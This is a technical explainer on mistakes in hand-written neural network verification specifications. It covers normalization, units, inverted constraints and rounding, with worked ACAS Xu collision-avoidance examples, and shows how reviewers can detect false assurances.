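# Errors in hand-written neural network specifications and how reviewers can catch them

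## What a specification file says and what a proof of it covers

Neural network verification means proving how a trained network behaves on every input in some region, whereas ordinary testing only samples the region. An engineer gives the network to a program called a verifier, along with a formal statement of how the network should behave. The verifier either proves the statement or finds an input that violates it. A proof covers exactly the statement supplied. People mostly write that statement by hand from a requirement in ordinary words, and if they make a mistake, the verifier can correctly prove a statement that doesn't match the requirement.

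One example is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one. The networks give each possible advisory a score, and one requirement is that a particular score never exceeds 1,500 when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The networks' raw outputs are on a different scale. The example files of CAISAR, a platform for specifying and verifying machine-learning software, convert a real-world score to a raw output by subtracting 7.5189 and dividing by 373.95, so a score of 1,500 becomes roughly 3.99. If a specification writer forgets the conversion and types 1500, the verifier searches for an input that pushes the raw output above 1,500, which corresponds to a real-world score of about 561,000. It correctly reports that no such input exists. The assessor then records the requirement as proved, although a network with scores of 100,000 would have passed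 the same check.

### Properties and counterexamples

For a verifier, a network is a function f that takes a fixed list of numbers and returns another list. The requirement is what people want of the network, in words and real-world quantities. The specification is the formal version that a tool can process, and it consists of one or more properties. Each property has a precondition P, which picks out the inputs that the property covers, and an output condition Q, which must then hold of the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, put the verifier's task in one line:

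for every input x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The property holds exactly when no counterexample exists.

### ACAS Xu and two of its properties

ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system, issues horizontal turn advisories. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. They explored neural networks as a replacement because the table's size was a concern for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verifier of the same name, describes the resulting array of 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but those simulations cannot rule out a fault at an untested input.

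Each network receives five numbers:

- ρ, the distance in feet from the own aircraft (the "ownship") to the other (the "intruder");
- θ, the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's heading;
- v_own, the ownship's speed in feet per second;
- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second.

Both angles are measured counter-clockwise in radians and lie between −π and π. The previous advisory and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks applies. The previous advisory has five possible values, and τ has nine, from 0 to 100 seconds.

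The network outputs five scores, one each for clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The lowest score determines the advisory, whereas most classifiers select the highest. MathWorks' MATLAB example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, switches to the usual convention by multiplying the final layer by −1 and rewriting every property to match.

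Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them will serve as examples throughout:

- Property 1: if the intruder is distant and significantly slower than the ownship, the COC score stays below a fixed threshold. In numbers, whenever ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, v_own ≥ 1,145 feet per second and v_int ≤ 60 feet per second, the COC score is at most 1,500.
- Property 3: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network does not advise COC. In numbers, whenever 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 feet per second, the COC score is not the lowest of the five.

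The numeric bounds in property 3 cover fewer cases than its wording suggests. In the file, "directly ahead" means an angle of at most 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees, to either side, and "moving towards" means ψ ≥ 3.10, where exactly head-on is π. Since angles stop at π and continue from −π, an intruder whose heading deviates slightly to the other side has a ψ near −3.1, which property 3 does not cover. A proof of property 3 therefore covers only about half of the nearly head-on encounters that the wording describes.

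### From a sentence to two files

The property is usually written in VNN-LIB and the network stored in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) proposes VNN-LIB as a standard. The standard builds on SMT-LIB, an existing language for logical formulas, and adopts ONNX, which machine-learning developers use to move models between frameworks.

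1. Engineers state it in words. For ACAS Xu, Cordeiro and colleagues credit the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software.
2. Someone replaces the words with numbers and units (by hand).
3. Someone converts those real-world values into network values, often with a script whose constants a person copied from elsewhere (by hand, at least in part).
4. Someone decides which numbered variable stands for which quantity, for instance X0 for ρ and Y0 for the COC score (by hand).
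5. Someone turns the required output condition into a description of its violation (by hand).
6. Export software writes the trained network to an ONNX file (automatic).
7. Someone chooses which ONNX file goes with which VNN-LIB file and starts the verifier (by hand, or through a script that a person wrote).

The writer already has to fill gaps at step 2. Property 1 has no upper limit on distance, but a verifier usually needs a bounded region, so the writer has to pick a limit. The other ACAS Xu properties don't settle which one to use, because property 6 stops at 62,000 feet and property 7 at 60,760.

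Published work contains errors at these steps. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate VNN-LIB with a cruise controller. Their formula limits its suggested acceleration to between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining the formula gives −1 to 3. A suggested acceleration of 2 would violate the formula but satisfy the explanation. For property 4, which concerns an intruder flying away ahead of the ownship, Katz and colleagues give the intruder's speed as 700 to 800 feet per second, while the MathWorks table gives 0 to 400. Specialists wrote these sources, and neither discrepancy would stop a verifier from running.

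Step 7 is easy to overlook because the VNN-LIB file does not identify its network. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, loads one of the 45 network files by its path and loads prop_3.vnnlib separately. But a property's meaning includes which networks it applies to. Katz and colleagues tested property 3 on 42 networks and left out the three for a previous advisory of COC ("clear of conflict") and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds, presumably because COC can be good advice when loss of vertical separation is at least a minute away. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs property 3 on all 45. When MathWorks did the same, the property held on 42 networks and failed on exactly the three that Katz and colleagues had left out, which someone with only the file and the verdicts would report as unsafe.

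### Reading a VNN-LIB file

The following file is a shortened version of an example from *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). It has two inputs instead of ten and includes the closing brackets missing from the original.

```
; Input bounds
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 0.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 0.0)))

; Output bounds
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The verifier skips any line that begins with a semicolon, which marks a comment. In the next line the operator comes before its arguments, so `(<= 0.0 X0)` means 0 ≤ X0. Together with `(<= X0 0.0)`, it fixes the first input at zero. The line after that does the same to the second input, and these two lines are the precondition. The last line is the output constraint, which holds when the first output is no greater than the second.

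The file is a query about whether any input satisfies all the `assert` lines at once. The result is "sat" (satisfiable) if such an input exists and "unsat" if none does. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) states the convention that the constraints define a counterexample. Unsat is therefore the good result, because it proves that no input violates the property. A verifier that runs out of time has established neither result.

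So the writer of the small file above presumably wanted the first output to exceed the second at the zero input. Nothing in the file confirms this, because a writer who wanted the opposite and forgot to negate the condition would have produced the same six lines. For property 3, the output constraint consists of four comparisons, Y0 ≤ Y1 through Y0 ≤ Y4, which together describe the outcome the property forbids, where COC has the lowest score.

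### Why the file is hard to check by eye

An ACAS Xu file is short because the networks have only five inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of a file for an image network with 792 inputs, where a requirement that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines. The length grows with the network because VNN-LIB 1.0 has no way to define something once and reuse it. The format also can't express "COC has the lowest score" directly, so a reviewer has to work it out from the four comparisons. *Verifying a specification*, part of the documentation for the higher-level specification language Vehicle, adds that a single property often splits into many queries "in a non-obvious manner".

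Cordeiro and colleagues also object to the negation in step 5. A property is a claim about all inputs, but in VNN-LIB the writer can only ask whether an input exists that meets certain conditions, and so has to negate the property without help.

Their most serious complaint is that version 1.0 has no formal syntax or semantics, so there is no definitive way to settle what an ambiguous file means. Even the rules for naming variables differ between accounts. Demarchi and colleagues require the names to match identifiers inside the ONNX file, whereas Roy and colleagues describe a fixed convention in which X stands for inputs and Y for outputs. Roy and colleagues also report that verifiers now accept mutually incompatible variants of the language. A writer also cannot state which kind of arithmetic the proof is about, even though networks run on rounded floating-point numbers and verifiers often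 treat those numbers as exact.

The meaning of an ONNX file is not precisely defined either. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation defines the convolution operator, a basic component of image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. An ONNX file can also contain part of the specification. Kaulen and colleagues list a competition benchmark on power grids in which the network itself computes violations of physical constraints, because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. Another, on aircraft taxiing, passes the inputs through to the outputs so that a constraint can relate the two. In such cases, a reviewer who reads only the VNN-LIB file will miss part of the property.

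*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version with a formal grammar and semantics. The VNN-COMP tutorial programme for 2026 still lists both the old and new versions, and reviewers will continue to encounter the old one.

### A sound verifier and a correct specification

An "unsat" result supports a requirement only if the verifier is sound, so that its proofs and counterexamples are genuine, and the specification file describes what people meant.

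Researchers have put a good deal of work into soundness, for good reason. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex for speed and conceded that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee sound results. A year later, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reported that a rounding bug had caused Reluplex to return spurious counterexamples on two safe ACAS Xu networks. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, uses sampling and local optimisation, and its description calls its "unsat" verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". An assessor should find out which tool produced the verdict and whether an "unsat" from that tool is a proof.

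A "sat" result is easier to check, since anyone can run the reported input through the network. The competition's organisers do this whenever verifiers disagree, and they accept a claimed violation only if the input produces it. An "unsat" result comes with no such input, which is one reason the competition includes benchmarks with known answers.

All of this work takes the file as given. In the case of the unscaled 1500, a sound verifier returns "unsat", and other sound verifiers would agree. A property can also fail even though the network's behaviour is acceptable. Katz and colleagues found that property 2, under which COC should never have the worst score for a distant and slow intruder, failed on 35 networks. The counterexamples were genuine, but the fault was in the property, because the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous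 advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

Proving that a network meets a correct specification establishes only what the specification states. Properties 1 and 3 concern the scores of one network at one moment, but whether an aircraft that follows the advisories stays clear of the other depends on how both move afterwards. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop of advisory and movement for an early prototype and found it unsafe. They also noted that most verification work considers the network alone.

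### Four kinds of mistake

Most errors in hand-written specifications fall into four categories. A false assurance is a proof that does not support the requirement, and a false alarm is a counterexample that does not violate it.

| Mistake | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input normalization | The bounds enclose a different region of network values from the one intended | Either one, because the verdict concerns the wrong inputs |
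| Units and scaling | A limit is off by a conversion factor | False assurance if the limit is too loose, as with the unscaled 1500; false alarm if it is too tight |
| Inverted output constraint | The file describes the wanted behaviour as if it were the violation | Usually a false alarm; false assurance if the network never does what people want |
| Vacuous precondition | No input satisfies the precondition | False assurance, whatever the network does |

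Suppose the constraint is inverted, so that the file for property 3 describes COC *not* having the lowest score. The verifier quickly finds such an output from a good network and returns "sat", and somebody investigates. But the worst possible network, which advises COC in every one of these head-on encounters, gets "unsat" and passes.

A reviewer with limited time should start with the properties that passed, because a false assurance gives nobody a reason to reopen the file. False alarms have a fair chance of being noticed, since each comes with a concrete input that an engineer will want to explain.

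## Checking that inputs are normalized as the network expects

Developers shift and rescale a network's inputs before training so that a distance in the tens of thousands and an angle below 4 end up with similar magnitudes. The trained network then needs inputs rescaled the same way, including during verification. For example, the limit of 55,947.691 feet in ACAS Xu property 1 usually appears as 0.6 in the file that a verifier reads. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, point out that the original paper gives the ACAS Xu properties in real-world values, while the versions encoded for the verifier Marabou use normalized ones. They use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between the numbers a domain expert reads and those the verifier checks. The VNN-LIB format has no place to record the conversion, so a reviewer has to reconstruct it.

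### Property 1, bound by bound

The conversion for each input is

network value = (real-world value − mean) / range.

Each input has its own mean and range, which stay fixed once the network is trained. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the ACAS Xu constants along with the lowest and highest permitted value of each input. Property 1 then becomes:

| Input | Real-world bounds | Mean | Range | Network values |
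|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0: distance ρ (feet) | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 0.6 to 0.67986 |
| X1: angle θ (radians) | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| X2: heading ψ (radians) | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| X3: ownship speed (feet per second) | 1,145 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| X4: intruder speed (feet per second) | 0 to 60 | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to −0.45 |

The normalized limit for distance is (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261, which is exactly 0.6. The ownship's limit is (1,145 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.45, and the intruder's is (60 − 600) / 1,200 = −0.45. The other end of each interval, such as 60,760 feet for distance, comes from the input's permitted range.

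The results match the bounds in CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*. They also match an early version of the same file in Alberti's *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax* (2021), which gives the upper distance limit as 0.6798577687. *Examples*, from the documentation of DNNV, another verification tool, has the same five means and ranges. These sources are probably not independent, because CAISAR took its values from the original authors' repository and others may well have done the same. Their agreement is good evidence about the published networks, but not about a network that has since been retrained.

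The limits are round numbers in the network's normalized units, which suggests that someone first chose 0.6, 0.45 and −0.45 and then converted them to feet and feet per second for publication. If so, an aviation expert may not be able to explain why the distance limit is 55,947.691 feet.

Distance is also the one irregular input. Each of the other four has its mean at the midpoint of its permitted interval, so its network values run from −0.5 to 0.5. The mean distance of 19,791 feet is well below the midpoint of 30,380, and the range of 60,261 is slightly less than the difference between the largest and smallest permitted distances. Network values for distance therefore run from −0.3284 to 0.6799, and a reviewer who assumes −0.5 to 0.5 will misread all of them.

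### Where the normalization happens

The training code is the best place to find the normalization constants, because it applied them to the training data. Reviewers often don't have this code and must look elsewhere.

Some network files contain their normalization constants. The .nnet format, a text format from 2016 first used for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, has one header line for the means and another for the ranges. Each line lists a value for every input, followed by one value for all the outputs. These lines can get lost when someone converts the file. The parser in CAISAR's *Module Nnet* treats the means as optional, and the file reader in the Python package pycasx returns the constants only on request.

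A .nnet file also lists the minimum and maximum of each input, so that software can keep inputs inside the training range. If the deployed software does this, it gives the network a distance of 60,760 feet for an intruder 100,000 feet away, and a proof of property 1 up to 60,760 feet covers that intruder. If the software doesn't do this, the proof doesn't cover intruders beyond 60,760 feet, although the requirement includes them.

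The normalization can also be inside the network. Sometimes it is a separate layer at the start, which is easy to see, but developers can fold it into the existing first layer. That layer multiplies the list of network values n by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b, so it computes Wn + b. Substituting n = (x − mean) / range gives the same result directly from the real-world values x:

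Wn + b = W′x + b′, where W′ = W / range and b′ = b − W′ · mean.

Here each column of W is divided by the range of the corresponding input. The new network has the same layers as the old one and takes feet and radians. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* includes code for the reverse step, because the α,β-CROWN settings it borrows are intended for the competition's networks. The code multiplies the first-layer weights by the ranges, adds W′ · mean to the constants, and converts the input bounds separately. Converting only the network or only the bounds leaves the network and the specification on different scales.

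MathWorks warns that the competition's ACAS Xu networks need rescaled inputs, whereas the ones it downloads itself take real-world values. An assessor can't tell the two versions apart by file name, because MathWorks gives names such as ACASXU_run2a_3_2_batch_2000.onnx for networks that take real-world values, and VeriVITAL loads a file with the same naming pattern together with VNN-LIB properties. The first-layer weights are a better clue. Folding the normalization into the network divides the distance weights by 60,261 but the angle weights by only 6.28, so if the distance weights are thousands of times smaller than the angle weights, the network probably already includes the normalization.

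Finally, the normalization may be in the deployment configuration, outside both the network and the training code. *Data Normalization Parameter Configuration*, a manual from the chip vendor Horizon, describes a preprocessing step whose constants an engineer must convert from the training mean and standard deviation and enter in a settings file. This adds another hand-made copy of the constants, which is the one the running system uses.

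### Missing normalization

Suppose the writer enters 55947.691, 1145 and 60 directly as the limits on X0, X3 and X4, but the network expects normalized inputs. As a normalized value, 55,947.691 corresponds to about 3.4 billion feet, more than twice the distance to the Moon. An ownship speed of 1,145 corresponds to 1.26 million feet per second. The range from 0 to 60, meant to describe a slow intruder, corresponds to speeds of 600 feet per second or more.

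The property could be found either to hold or to fail. ACAS Xu networks are piecewise linear, so their scores tend to keep rising or falling linearly far outside the training data. Whether the COC score is above or below its threshold in that region has nothing to do with collision avoidance.

An unconverted distance in the thousands stands out in a file whose other numbers are below 1, but an unconverted angle doesn't. Suppose the writer of property 3 converts the distance and the speeds but leaves θ between −0.06 and 0.06. Those bounds look plausible, but on the network's scale 0.06 means 0.377 radians, or 21.6 degrees, instead of the 3.4 degrees in the requirement. The verifier must then prove the property over a sector more than six times as wide, and it may report a violation for an intruder 15 degrees from straight ahead.

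### Double normalization

One software setting can cause either mistake. When Marabou's Python interface loads a .nnet file, an option called `normalize` determines whether to build the normalization into the network. It is off by default, and the documentation tells users to write normalized properties in that case. The outcome depends on the file and the option together:

| Bounds in the specification | `normalize` off | `normalize` on |
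|---|---|---|
| Real-world values | Missing normalization | Correct |
| Network values | Correct | Double normalization |

Double normalization puts the limit of 0.6 through the formula again as if it were a distance of 0.6 feet: (0.6 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = −0.3284. A distance of zero has the same network value to four decimal places.

If both ends of each interval are normalized twice, as they are with the option above, property 1 covers only a tiny region of inputs. In that region, the aircraft are 0.6 to 0.68 feet apart, the ownship is moving at about half a foot per second, and the intruder's speed is slightly negative. Aircraft that close have already collided, so an unsat verdict doesn't show that the property holds for the distances it was meant to cover.

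The result is different if a script converts the requirement's limits twice but takes the outer ends from the permitted range, correctly converted once. The lower limit on distance then excludes only 0.6 feet out of 60,760, so the property covers practically every distance, which by itself would tend to cause false alarms. But in property 1, the upper limit on the intruder's speed becomes −0.5004, just below the range's minimum of −0.5. The bounds contradict each other, so the verifier returns unsat for any network.

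### Wrong constants and wrong order

Constants from another training run are harder to notice because the bounds they produce look normal. If a team retrains an ACAS Xu network on new encounters whose mean distance is 22,000 feet, keeps the range at 60,261, and reuses the old specification, the lower bound of 0.6 will correspond to 58,157 feet instead of 55,948. The proof then won't cover the distances in between, which make up nearly half of the interval that property 1 is meant to include. Nobody has edited the specification, so comparing file versions won't reveal the problem.

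The divisor is another source of error, since "range" sounds like maximum minus minimum. The Vehicle tutorial calculates it that way, using limits of 0 and 1,200 feet per second for ownship speed, and so divides by 1,200. MathWorks and DNNV both give 1,100. The right divisor is whichever one the network's developers used, so the tutorial isn't necessarily wrong. Dividing by 1,200 changes the lower limit on ownship speed in property 1 from 0.45 to 495 / 1,200 = 0.4125, and the upper limit from 0.5 to 0.4583. For a network trained with 1,100, those two values correspond to about 1,104 and 1,154 feet per second. The requirement covers 1,145 to 1,200, so the proof would cover only a sixth of the intended speeds.

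The inputs can be in the wrong order even when every constant is correct. If the writer of property 1 swaps X3 and X4, the ownship flies at 100 to 155 feet per second and the intruder at 1,140 to 1,200, the opposite of the encounter in the requirement. All the bounds remain within their permitted ranges, so a tool has no basis for reporting an error. Documentation can contribute to this mistake, as when CAISAR's introduces the two speeds first and the distance third, although the network takes the distance first and the speeds last.

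Swapping the two angles is harder for a reviewer to notice. The two angles have the same mean and range, so the converted numbers are correct but in the wrong positions. For property 3, the swap turns an intruder approaching head-on into one directly behind the ownship, flying in the same direction.

### Images and the size of a perturbation

Specifications for image networks mostly concern local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image close to a given one. "Close" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than some amount ε. Developers commonly rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so an ε of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 steps on the original scale. Preprocessing then typically subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, using separate values for each colour channel.

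The mean has no effect on ε, because it cancels when one subtracts the original pixel from the changed one:

(x + ε − mean) / deviation − (x − mean) / deviation = ε / deviation.

With a standard deviation of 0.25, a perturbation of 8/255 in the picture becomes 32/255 in network values. If the writer forgets to divide 8/255 by the standard deviation, the proof covers changes of only 2/255 in the picture, a quarter of the claimed size. This gives false assurance, and the results will look good because smaller perturbations are easier to verify. A report that claims robustness "at 8/255" should state whether that number applies before or after normalization.

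It is easy to overlook normalization when using DNNV's robustness example, which adds ε to the network's input, subtracts ε from it, and leaves the value of ε to the user. If that input is a normalized image, the user has to divide ε by the normalization scale. The ACAS Xu example on the same page normalizes its bounds explicitly.

The limits on valid pixels need converting too. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, pixels from 0 to 1 become network inputs from −2 to 2. If the writer instead limits the inputs to between 0 and 1, the specification allows only pixels between 0.5 and 0.75.

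Channel order matters because the standard deviations can differ between channels. Suppose the deviation is 0.25 for red and 0.20 for blue, and the specification swaps them. If the requirement is robustness to changes of up to 8/255 in every channel, the specification then allows red to change by 10/255 but blue by only 6.4/255. A proof with these bounds doesn't establish the required robustness, because it leaves out larger changes to blue. The channels themselves can also be reversed, since some image software stores blue first, and the verifier may then be analysing a picture with red and blue exchanged.

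### Checking the conversion

A reviewer can start by recomputing each input bound by hand. ACAS Xu has five inputs with two bounds each, so a property takes ten short calculations. The normalization constants should come from the training code or the original network file, because copying them from the script that produced the specification would repeat any mistakes in that script.

Small rounding differences are normal, but their direction matters. DNNV rounds π up to 3.141593, which includes every heading up to π. Vehicle rounds it down to 3.141592, which leaves out less than a millionth of a radian. The gap hardly matters for an aircraft's heading, but the proof doesn't cover it, and rounding outwards would avoid it.

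The next step is to convert the file's bounds back:

real-world value = network value × range + mean.

It helps to convert the input bounds back to physical units before looking at the requirement, and to write the result as a sentence, such as "the intruder is 55,948 to 60,760 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second". A distance of 3.4 billion feet or a negative airspeed is obvious in this form. A value outside the permitted range is worth checking, though it isn't always a mistake. For example, Property 6 allows distances up to 62,000 feet, which normalize to 0.7004, although the permitted range ends at 0.6799.

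Both calculations have the same blind spot. If the constants are wrong, the forward and backward conversions agree with each other, and neither can detect a verifier option that normalizes the bounds again. The assessor also needs one logged input from the running system, with its values both before and after preprocessing. For ACAS Xu, a suitable input is the start of an encounter in which the intruder comes from the left, taken from the examples by MathWorks:

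| Input | Real-world value | Expected network value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 43,736 | 0.3974 |
| Angle to intruder | π/2 | 0.25 |
| Intruder's heading | −0.4296 | −0.0684 |
| Ownship speed | 954.6 | 0.2769 |
| Intruder speed | 1,050 | 0.375 |

The five values passed to the network are all different, so swapping two of them would produce a visible error. None of the speeds or distances is close to its mean. An intruder speed of 600 would be a poor choice because 600 is the mean, so it normalizes to 0 whatever the divisor. For an image network, a plain red image will reveal reversed color channels.

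The assessor can recover the normalization constants from two logged inputs, without access to the training code. If real-world values a and b become network values n_a and n_b, then range = (b − a) / (n_b − n_a) and mean = a − range × n_a. For distance, MathWorks gives rounded values of −0.3284 for 0 feet and 0.6799 for 60,760 feet, so the range is about 60,260 feet and the mean is about 19,790 feet.

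The last step is to run the logged input through the exact network file that the verifier loaded and compare the scores with those in the log. Marabou has a function for evaluating a .nnet network at a single point, with separate options for normalizing the inputs and converting the outputs back. Both options are off by default, so the assessor has to set them to match the scale of the logged numbers.

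If there is no log, reviewers can use a published example instead. In the encounter above, with COC as the previous advisory and τ = 0 in the network's file name, MathWorks reports that the network first advises COC. As the distance falls and the other four inputs stay the same, the advice changes to weak right, then strong right, and finally strong left when the aircraft are almost touching. Reproducing that sequence is a much better test than reproducing a single COC, which a network with badly normalized inputs could return by chance.

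## Checking units, thresholds and scaling

A file with correctly normalized input bounds can still set the wrong limit on an output. It can also contain a number that someone entered in the wrong unit or rounded in the wrong direction before normalizing it.

### Output thresholds

As in the opening example, a writer converts property 1's limit of 1,500 by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the range, which gives 3.9911. Forgetting to do so is only one of the possible mistakes, and they don't all err in the same direction:

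| Limit on Y0 | How the writer got it | Score it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9911 | Correct conversion | 1,500 |
| 1500 | No conversion | 560,932 |
| 4.0112 | Divided by the range without subtracting the mean | 1,507.5 |
| −0.00943 | Converted twice | 3.99 |

Converting the limit twice makes it too strict, the opposite of not converting it at all. The limit drops below the mean score of 7.5, so ordinary scores violate it and the verifier reports a false alarm. The same happens if the network file already converts its outputs to real-world scores and the writer still enters 3.9911. Forgetting to subtract the mean loosens this limit by only half a percent, but the error would be serious for a network whose mean output is large compared with the limit.

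Of the ten ACAS Xu properties, only property 1 compares a score with a fixed number. The other nine compare scores with each other, and because all five scores share one mean and one range, rescaling doesn't change their order. A team can therefore check those nine correctly without considering output scaling. The Vehicle tutorial leaves property 1 as an exercise and warns that the outputs make it harder to specify. If a network's outputs are scaled with different constants, as a steering angle and a speed might be, even comparisons between them need conversion.

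Some output conversions aren't linear. Kaulen and colleagues list an object-detection benchmark whose properties apply to the network's raw outputs and require a confidence score above "a preset threshold", but they don't give the threshold's value or scale. Detectors commonly turn a raw output into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−y)). A confidence of 0.9 then corresponds to a raw output of about 2.2, so a writer who enters 0.9 as the raw limit requires a confidence of only about 0.71.

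### Feet, metres and degrees

Published descriptions of ACAS Xu disagree about its units. Katz and colleagues give distances in feet and speeds in feet per second. The comments in the Vehicle specification label the same inputs as metres and metres per second but keep the same numbers, so the distance in property 3 still ranges from 1,500 to 1,800. Alberti and colleagues print the limits of property 1 without any units.

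A reviewer can tell from the numbers that feet are correct. The largest permitted distance, 60,760 feet, is ten nautical miles to within about a foot, whereas 60,760 metres is 32.8 nautical miles. The largest permitted speed, 1,200, would be about three and a half times the speed of sound if it were in metres per second.

The wrong comments don't affect the tutorial's verdict, because the verifier doesn't use them, but they are dangerous to a writer who believes them. If the requirement is in feet and the writer converts it to metres to match the comments, the distances in property 3 become 457 to 549. The network's inputs are in feet, so the file no longer covers any of the intended distances.

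In property 1, the same conversion makes some bounds too loose and others too strict. The lower limits on distance and ownship speed fall to 17,053 and 349, which adds many encounters that the requirement doesn't cover. The upper limit on the intruder's speed falls from 60 to 18.3, which removes about 70 percent of the intended speeds. A counterexample might therefore come from an encounter outside the requirement, and a proof would not cover most of the slow intruders the requirement includes.

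The tutorial also gives the wrong maximum distance. It uses 60,261, the divisor from the normalization formula, instead of the largest permitted distance. Normalization still uses the right divisor because the minimum is 0, and property 3 is unaffected because its distances are short. However, the specification also uses the maximum to decide which inputs are valid, so anyone who reuses it for property 1 will leave out the last 499 feet, about a tenth of that property's distance interval.

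Writers can make a similar mistake with angles, since ACAS Xu takes angles in radians but issues turn advisories in degrees per second. If a writer defines "directly ahead" as within 3.4 degrees on either side and enters bounds of ±3.4, the bounds exceed a full circle and the property covers intruders in every direction. For a network that takes degrees, bounds of ±0.06 copied from a requirement in radians would cover a sector 57 times too narrow, making the property easier to prove.

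### Pixels and percentages

The effect of an image perturbation of size 1 depends on how pixel values are scaled. If they run from 0 to 255, the perturbation changes each value by at most one step. If they run from 0 to 1, it can turn any image into any other, so a robustness property must fail unless the network gives the same answer for every image.

Kaulen and colleagues describe one image benchmark with a perturbation of 1/255 and another, on traffic signs, with perturbations of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The traffic-sign description doesn't state the scale, which is presumably 0 to 255. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the winning verifier found counterexamples for 42 traffic-sign instances and no verifier proved any. Either easily fooled networks or perturbations on the wrong scale would produce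 these results, so they can't confirm the scale.

The reverse mistake is worse for an assessor. If the network takes pixel values from 0 to 255 and the writer enters 1/255 as the largest allowed change, the proof covers changes of less than one hundredth of a step. An 8-bit image can't store a change that small, so the proof covers only the original image.

Percentages also need a stated base. A Collins Aerospace benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components perturbs its inputs by between 5 and 40 percent, but its description doesn't specify what those percentages are relative to. If an input were a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius, 5 percent of the reading would be 1 degree. The same temperature is 293 kelvin, and 5 percent of that is nearly 15 degrees. Five percent of the sensor's full range would give a third value.

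### Rounded constants

Rounding is usually harmless, but it can remove the most important inputs. Property 3 covers headings from 3.10 to π, an interval only 0.0416 radians wide. If the writer shortens π to 3.14, the file omits about 4 percent of that interval, including the exactly head-on encounter at π.

The tutorial's value for π, 3.141592, is much closer, and the divisor uses it too. The two roundings therefore cancel at the upper end, where 3.141592 / (2 × 3.141592) is exactly 0.5. If the running system divides by a more accurate 2π, the proof does include head-on encounters, but it misses a strip at the lower end, between 3.10 and about 3.1000006.

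Rounding the input bounds outwards avoids such gaps. The safe way to round an output limit depends on the query. For property 1, the verifier searches for a Y0 at or above the limit, so the writer should round the limit down. Rounding 3.9911256 to 3.991 makes the verifier search for scores from 1,499.95 upwards, and an unsat verdict still establishes the requirement. Rounding to 4 would leave scores between 1,500 and 1,503.3 unchecked. Because the search includes the limit itself, an unsat verdict also satisfies both versions of the requirement in Alberti and colleagues, whose formula requires a score below 1,500 while their code allows exactly 1,500.

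*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a benchmark in which an image-segmentation network must get more than 1,314 pixels right, given as 90 percent of the total. The images measure 31 by 47 pixels, or 1,457 in all, and 90 percent of that is 1,311.3, so the limit is about three pixels too strict. This error is in the safe direction because a proof still supports the 90 percent claim, but a counterexample with 1,312 correct pixels would be a false alarm.

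Rounding also affects counterexamples. The Vehicle tutorial prints one for property 3 with a heading of 3.09999732, but the precondition requires at least 3.10, so strictly speaking the input isn't a counterexample. A valid one does exist, because the network is one of three that Katz and colleagues left out, and MathWorks found that the property fails on all three. An assessor with such a result should raise the heading to 3.10, run the network again and check whether COC still has the lowest score.

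When an output is very close to a limit, whether it counts as a violation can depend on the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of floating-point rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001 on the outputs. With the tolerance, more counterexamples were accepted as valid, so more "unsat" answers were wrong. The number of incorrect results in the main track rose from 62 to 495, mostly because of SobolBox, whose "unsat" verdicts aren't proofs. For ACAS Xu, that tolerance equals less than a thousandth of a point in an advisory's score.

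### How the competition reviews its benchmarks

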